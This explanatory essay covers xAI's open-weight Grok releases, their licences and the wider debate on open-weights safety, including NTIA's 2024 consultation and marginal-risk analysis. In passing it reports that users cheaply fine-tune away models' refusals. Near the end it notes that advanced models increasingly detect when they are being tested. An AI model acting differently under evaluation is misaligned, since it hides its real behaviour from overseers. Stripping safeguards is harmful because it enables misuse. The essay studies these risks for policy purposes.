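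xAI released less with Grok 2 in most other respects. The European Open Source AI Index, a database that the Dutch Research Council helps fund, records how much developers disclose. Its *Grok 2* entry marks only the finished model's weights as available. The researchers found no base model, training code, paper or information about the data, and the model card contains only instructions for use. xAI also did not supply its own code for running the model, and directs users to SGLang, a separate open source program.

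The licence was also much tighter than Apache 2.0. The version dated 4 November (xAI, 2025) grants a revocable right to use Grok 2.5 for research and other non-commercial purposes. Companies may use it commercially only if they and their affiliates follow xAI's acceptable use policy. Nobody may use the model or its outputs to train another general-purpose model, apart from fine-tuned versions of Grok. This is hard to reconcile with a later clause, under which the agreement places no restrictions on outputs. Anyone who distributes the model or a product containing it must display "Powered by xAI". A user who breaks the terms immediately loses the licence and must delete every copy. The same applies to a user who sues anyone on the ground that the model infringes a copyright or patent, unless the other side sued first.

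These terms rule out the "open source" label even under the older definition for software, which forbids restrictions on fields of use. Tech Newsday's *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5* (2025) suggested "source-available" instead, but xAI made hardly any source code available. "Open weights with a restrictive licence" is more accurate. xAI withheld information about both models, but it had let people do nearly anything with what they received of Grok-1.

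When Musk announced Grok 2.5, he also promised to open Grok 3 in about six months. Alomar (2025) reported this on 24 August in *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*, so the release was due around the end of February 2026. Early that February, someone on X asked Musk whether xAI would open the model, and he answered "Yes". TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) treated this answer as fulfilling the pledge, but Musk had only repeated the pledge.

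xAI does not appear to have followed through. 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* reports complaints on Reddit that the model was still unreleased a year after the promise. A summary of a Reddit thread is poor evidence on its own. Still, a release of Grok 3 would have been easy to notice, and when Musk testified in April 2026, two months after the date he had given, he spoke of opening xAI's advanced models as something still to come.

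xAI did open a program in 2026, Grok Build, a command-line tool for working with Grok on a user's own files. In July, users discovered that running it in a folder could upload the whole folder to xAI's cloud storage. One user who ran it in his home directory reported that it uploaded his SSH keys (which give access to other computers), his password database and his photos, according to Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. xAI switched the feature off, and Musk promised that the company would delete everything it had collected. Within about a day of the outcry, xAI published the tool's entire code under Apache 2.0, which Willison presumed was meant to win back trust.

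Grok Build has a better claim to be open source than any of xAI's models. It is ordinary software with all of its code published, so users worried about their files can read how the tool handles them. xAI also noted that people could now run it with a model on their own computers. They could not use Grok 3 this way, because the release did not include its weights.

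## What the release meant for the debate on open-weights safety

xAI can revoke a user's right to Grok 2.5 if the user breaks its terms. It kept no such control over Grok-1, and even a revocable licence would not have erased the copies on other people's computers. In March 2024, this loss of control was one of the main worries of people who opposed publishing the weights of powerful models.

### The dispute in March 2024

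*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), published two days before Musk sued OpenAI, described both sides of the dispute. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it and block those who abuse it. If it publishes the weights, it can do neither for copies that others run, and criminals have no reason to obey the licence. Users can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) was among the papers that had warned that open weights would help malicious users.

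Supporters of open weights replied that outsiders could examine such models for faults, and that a few companies would otherwise decide for everyone what AI may do. Kapoor and colleagues had some sympathy with this side, but cautioned that publishing weights allows scrutiny without guaranteeing that anyone will do it. Several of the 25 authors had a professional interest in this side of the debate, including staff of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla AI, as well as Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative.

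Musk's lawsuit set off a cruder version of the same argument on X, which Confino (2024) reported in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*. The investor Vinod Khosla called the litigation "a massive distraction", and Marc Andreessen, also an investor, accused Khosla of "lobbying to ban open source". Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?", comparing AI to the American atomic bomb programme. He thought the United States had to beat China in AI.

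Andreessen called the comparison between AI and the nuclear bomb absurd, because "AI isn't nukes, it's math". If the comparison held, he wrote, OpenAI would need armed guards, vetted staff and constant internal surveillance, but its actual security was like "swiss cheese". He assumed that China was already downloading the American labs' research every night.

Both men had money at stake, as The Peak's *The billionaires are fighting about AI again* pointed out. Khosla's firm had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019. Andreessen's point about theft is still fair, since secrecy does little against a government that can steal the weights. His point does not apply to ordinary scammers, who cannot break into OpenAI but can download open weights. Khosla's comparison was about the most advanced AI, but Grok-1 was behind GPT-4 even on xAI's own figures.

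xAI released Grok-1 on the twentieth day of a 30-day period for public comment on open weights, held by the US government. President Biden had ordered a report on the subject in October 2023, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, had to produce it. NTIA (2024) published its request for comments on 26 February. Its questions included whether the government should support or restrict the publication of weights.

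### Marginal risk

Comparisons with the atomic bomb don't help much in judging a particular model. Kapoor and colleagues proposed looking instead at marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow. For example, a language model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so does the public internet.

Kapoor and colleagues use a six-step method to judge whether an open model adds to a harm. An analyst first names a threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes how much of this harm already happens and what defences exist. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that the open model adds to the harm, considers how easily people could defend against the addition, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and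 found six of them incomplete. Those six might still have been right, but they had not shown that open models increased the harm.

The team also worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because image models can run on a phone or laptop, users had fine-tuned them to depict particular victims, and there were already several documented cases of harm.

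### Applying the six steps to Grok-1

Grok-1 produces only text, so the plausible threats were scam emails, propaganda, help with hacking and advice on making weapons. An attacker would have needed a server with eight 80 GB GPUs. Kapoor and colleagues give a rental price of $1.80 an hour for one such GPU in February 2024, so eight would have cost $14.40 an hour, or about $350 a day. An organised criminal group could afford that, but Mixtral and Llama 2 would have cost an eighth as much to run, because at 8 bits per weight each fits on one such GPU (Llama 2 only just).

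These harms existed before Grok-1. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that resulted from the consultation, NTIA wrote that Llama 2 may have helped attackers steal employees' login details. The report was published four months after Grok-1's release, and in it NTIA also wrote that no current model gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. An endnote mentions AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as a possible exception.

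Existing defences did not depend on which model an attacker used. Email filters screen for scam messages whether a person or a program wrote them. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill.

The fourth step, evidence of added harm, requires a comparison with what people could already download. In the Vector Institute's small test, Grok-1 had no large advantage over Mixtral. The best reason to suspect a larger advantage is the programming score xAI reported, which may not come from the released checkpoint. GPT-4, which anyone could subscribe to, scored higher.

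OpenAI could monitor GPT-4's users. It told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to stop several state-backed groups from using its models for hacking, which it could not have done if it had published the weights. NTIA accepted that keeping the model closed had helped, but noted that the hackers had chosen closed models even though open ones were available.

Grok-1 had no safety training, but this made little difference to an attacker. Llama 2's chat version refuses many requests, yet researchers cited by NTIA had already removed the refusals from its 13-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Meta and Mistral had also published base versions of their models, which had no such training to remove. Grok-1 was also hard to use, because it was huge and did not reliably follow instructions. That did not make it safe, since a base model like Grok-1 will tend to write another scam email when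 given several.

The lack of safety training mattered more to well-meaning users, because a company building a product on Grok-1 had to do all of that training itself. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that developers of open models state which safety measures they took and which they leave to others. xAI stated only that it had not fine-tuned the model.

Grok-1's size was an advantage for new defences, because a small model on someone's laptop is much harder to find. NTIA noted that people are more likely to run large models in commercial data centres, which makes legal measures such as takedown requests more effective.

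The argument that Grok-1 posed little risk relies almost entirely on comparisons with similar models, since no one seems to have published a test of how much Grok-1 itself could help an attacker. Better fine-tuning or cheaper hardware could later have made it more useful to attackers. But Mixtral and Llama 2 would have benefited from the same improvements, so releasing Grok-1 probably added very little risk.

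### Safety testing and research

xAI does not appear to have published any safety evaluation with the weights. Neither its announcement nor the package contained any test results, and its earlier model card was for the chatbot. The Vector Institute's toxicity scores covered only offensive language, which has little to do with hacking or weapons.

Outsiders could in principle run the missing tests themselves, which is one of the stronger arguments for publishing weights. They could also study the model's internals, as Lo and colleagues did with its experts. Because a downloaded copy doesn't change, other researchers can repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire their closed models. Even the lack of safety training can be useful. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed.

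Much other safety research was impossible with what xAI released:

- To find out whether a model exaggerates the biases in its training text, researchers have to compare the two, which requires the text.
- Studies of memorisation also need the data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, told NTIA that Google researchers had credited its public dataset and models with making one such study possible.
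- To see when a model acquires a dangerous ability, researchers need checkpoints from different points in training, and xAI published only the last.
- Anyone studying how well refusals resist manipulation needs a model that refuses. Llama 2's chat version was useful for this, but the released Grok-1 had no refusals to test.

xAI has released Grok-1 only as a base model and Grok 2 only after fine-tuning, so researchers cannot compare a base model with its fine-tuned version to measure what xAI's fine-tuning changed.

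The cost of a server able to run Grok-1 deterred casual attackers, but it also reduced scrutiny by deterring students and small charities. NTIA considered access to weights necessary for most useful testing but not enough for a thorough examination.

### Reactions and the precedent

The New York Times article *In Latest A.I. War Escalation, Elon Musk Releases Chatbot Code* presented the release chiefly as a move against OpenAI. It also said Musk had "waded further into a heated debate" over whether openness makes AI safer or makes it easier to misuse.

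Some people who follow AI safety were more interested in the model's size and cost. In one online discussion, a commenter said Grok-1 was much larger than its performance had suggested, and another was struck that xAI had published a model straight after pre-training. A third had heard that removing a fine-tuned model's refusals cost about $1,000, and wondered whether fine-tuning Grok-1 would cost a hundred or a thousand times as much. ModelScope later adapted the model to a narrow task on a single server, so the higher guesses would apply only to a full chatbot.

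Although Grok-1 posed little risk, xAI may still have set a bad example. Grok-1 had about three quarters more parameters than Falcon-180B, an earlier open model from Abu Dhabi, and Musk gave six days' notice of its release. Data Phoenix rightly called the number of parameters only a broad guide to performance. But if a developer released a much more capable model in the same way, with no published tests, outsiders would discover its dangers only when nobody could withdraw it.

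Marginal risk is not a sufficient guide to releasing models, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Each might therefore add little risk while the total grows. NTIA warned against using marginal risk this way, writing that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. Kapoor and colleagues also admit that their method is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh risks against benefits and leaves out unforeseen dangers.

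In response to NTIA's consultation, Anthony Barrett proposed that developers first offer controlled access to a model and publish its weights only if no substantial harm appears over a sufficient period. xAI had, in effect, done something similar by selling access to Grok for about four months. However, its customers used the fine-tuned chatbot, so their experience was a poor test of what people might do with the base model.

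### NTIA's conclusions

NTIA received 332 comments and reported in July 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed thresholds and be ready to act. Among other things, it wanted to measure how long new abilities in the best closed models take to appear in open ones.

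Grok-1 seems to have had little or no influence on these conclusions. NTIA's list of companies and institutes that had published weights includes Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral but not xAI. The endnotes quote dozens of organisations but do not mention xAI or Grok. The agency used Mixtral as its example of a model distributed by BitTorrent, although xAI had used the same method midway through the consultation. It also observed that a company can open a base model and build a closed consumer product on it, as xAI had done, but gave no example.

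The government's main study of open-weights models, by NTIA, barely mentions Grok-1, the largest release of the consultation period. Size cannot be the reason, since NTIA was studying models with at least 10 billion parameters and Grok-1 was far larger. Perhaps so few people were using it that there was little evidence to cite.

### Musk's own warnings

Musk had long warned about AI. Rai (2024), reporting on the lawsuit, counted him among the most outspoken people on its dangers. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The letter called on developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

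Releasing Grok-1's weights did not break the letter's terms, because Grok-1 was weaker than GPT-4. The release is harder to reconcile with the letter's underlying idea that people should be able to stop when AI becomes dangerous, because nobody can recall published weights.

Musk would probably answer that concentrated control is the greater danger. The New York Times reported his argument that technology this important should not belong solely to giants such as Google and Microsoft. This position is coherent and supports publishing a model like Grok-1, which added little risk. But it also supports publishing xAI's strongest models unless they are too dangerous, and Musk has not given danger as his reason for keeping them closed. At the 2026 trial, he testified that for-profit AI, which includes xAI, carries some safety risk.

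### The same arguments in 2026

In 2024 open models trailed the best closed ones, but people could only roughly estimate the gap. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told NTIA that it was about a year and a half, while the company Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, argued that the gap was closing. It calculated that an open model took about 28 months to approach GPT-2, while Llama 2 took only eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta thought that no general estimate was possible.

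The gap has since narrowed. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

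A short gap between closed and open models makes an open release less significant in one respect, since an attacker could have used a closed model of similar ability a few months earlier. But the closed model's developer can monitor its users. NTIA had also hoped that the best closed models would give early warning of what open ones would be able to do, and three months gives a government very little time to act.

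Kapoor and colleagues' reassuring conclusion about finding software flaws automatically also needs revisiting. They assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Moonshot evidently considered the danger serious, because it removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the new model's gain over it.

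Removing material before release is one of the few precautions a company can take when it will have no control afterwards, but users may be able to undo it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that less than a month after the release of Evo, an open model trained on DNA, users had fine-tuned it on proteins from viruses that infect humans. The centre concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is "far from final".

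Researchers still rely on marginal risk but seldom measure it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. Testing has also become harder because advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The framework reserves its most intensive checks, including an outside audit and continuous monitoring, for open models that surpass the best closed ones. Grok-1 would not have needed those checks, but it would have needed the basic comparison with models such as Mixtral and GPT-4. xAI published such comparisons for mathematics and programming but not for misuse.
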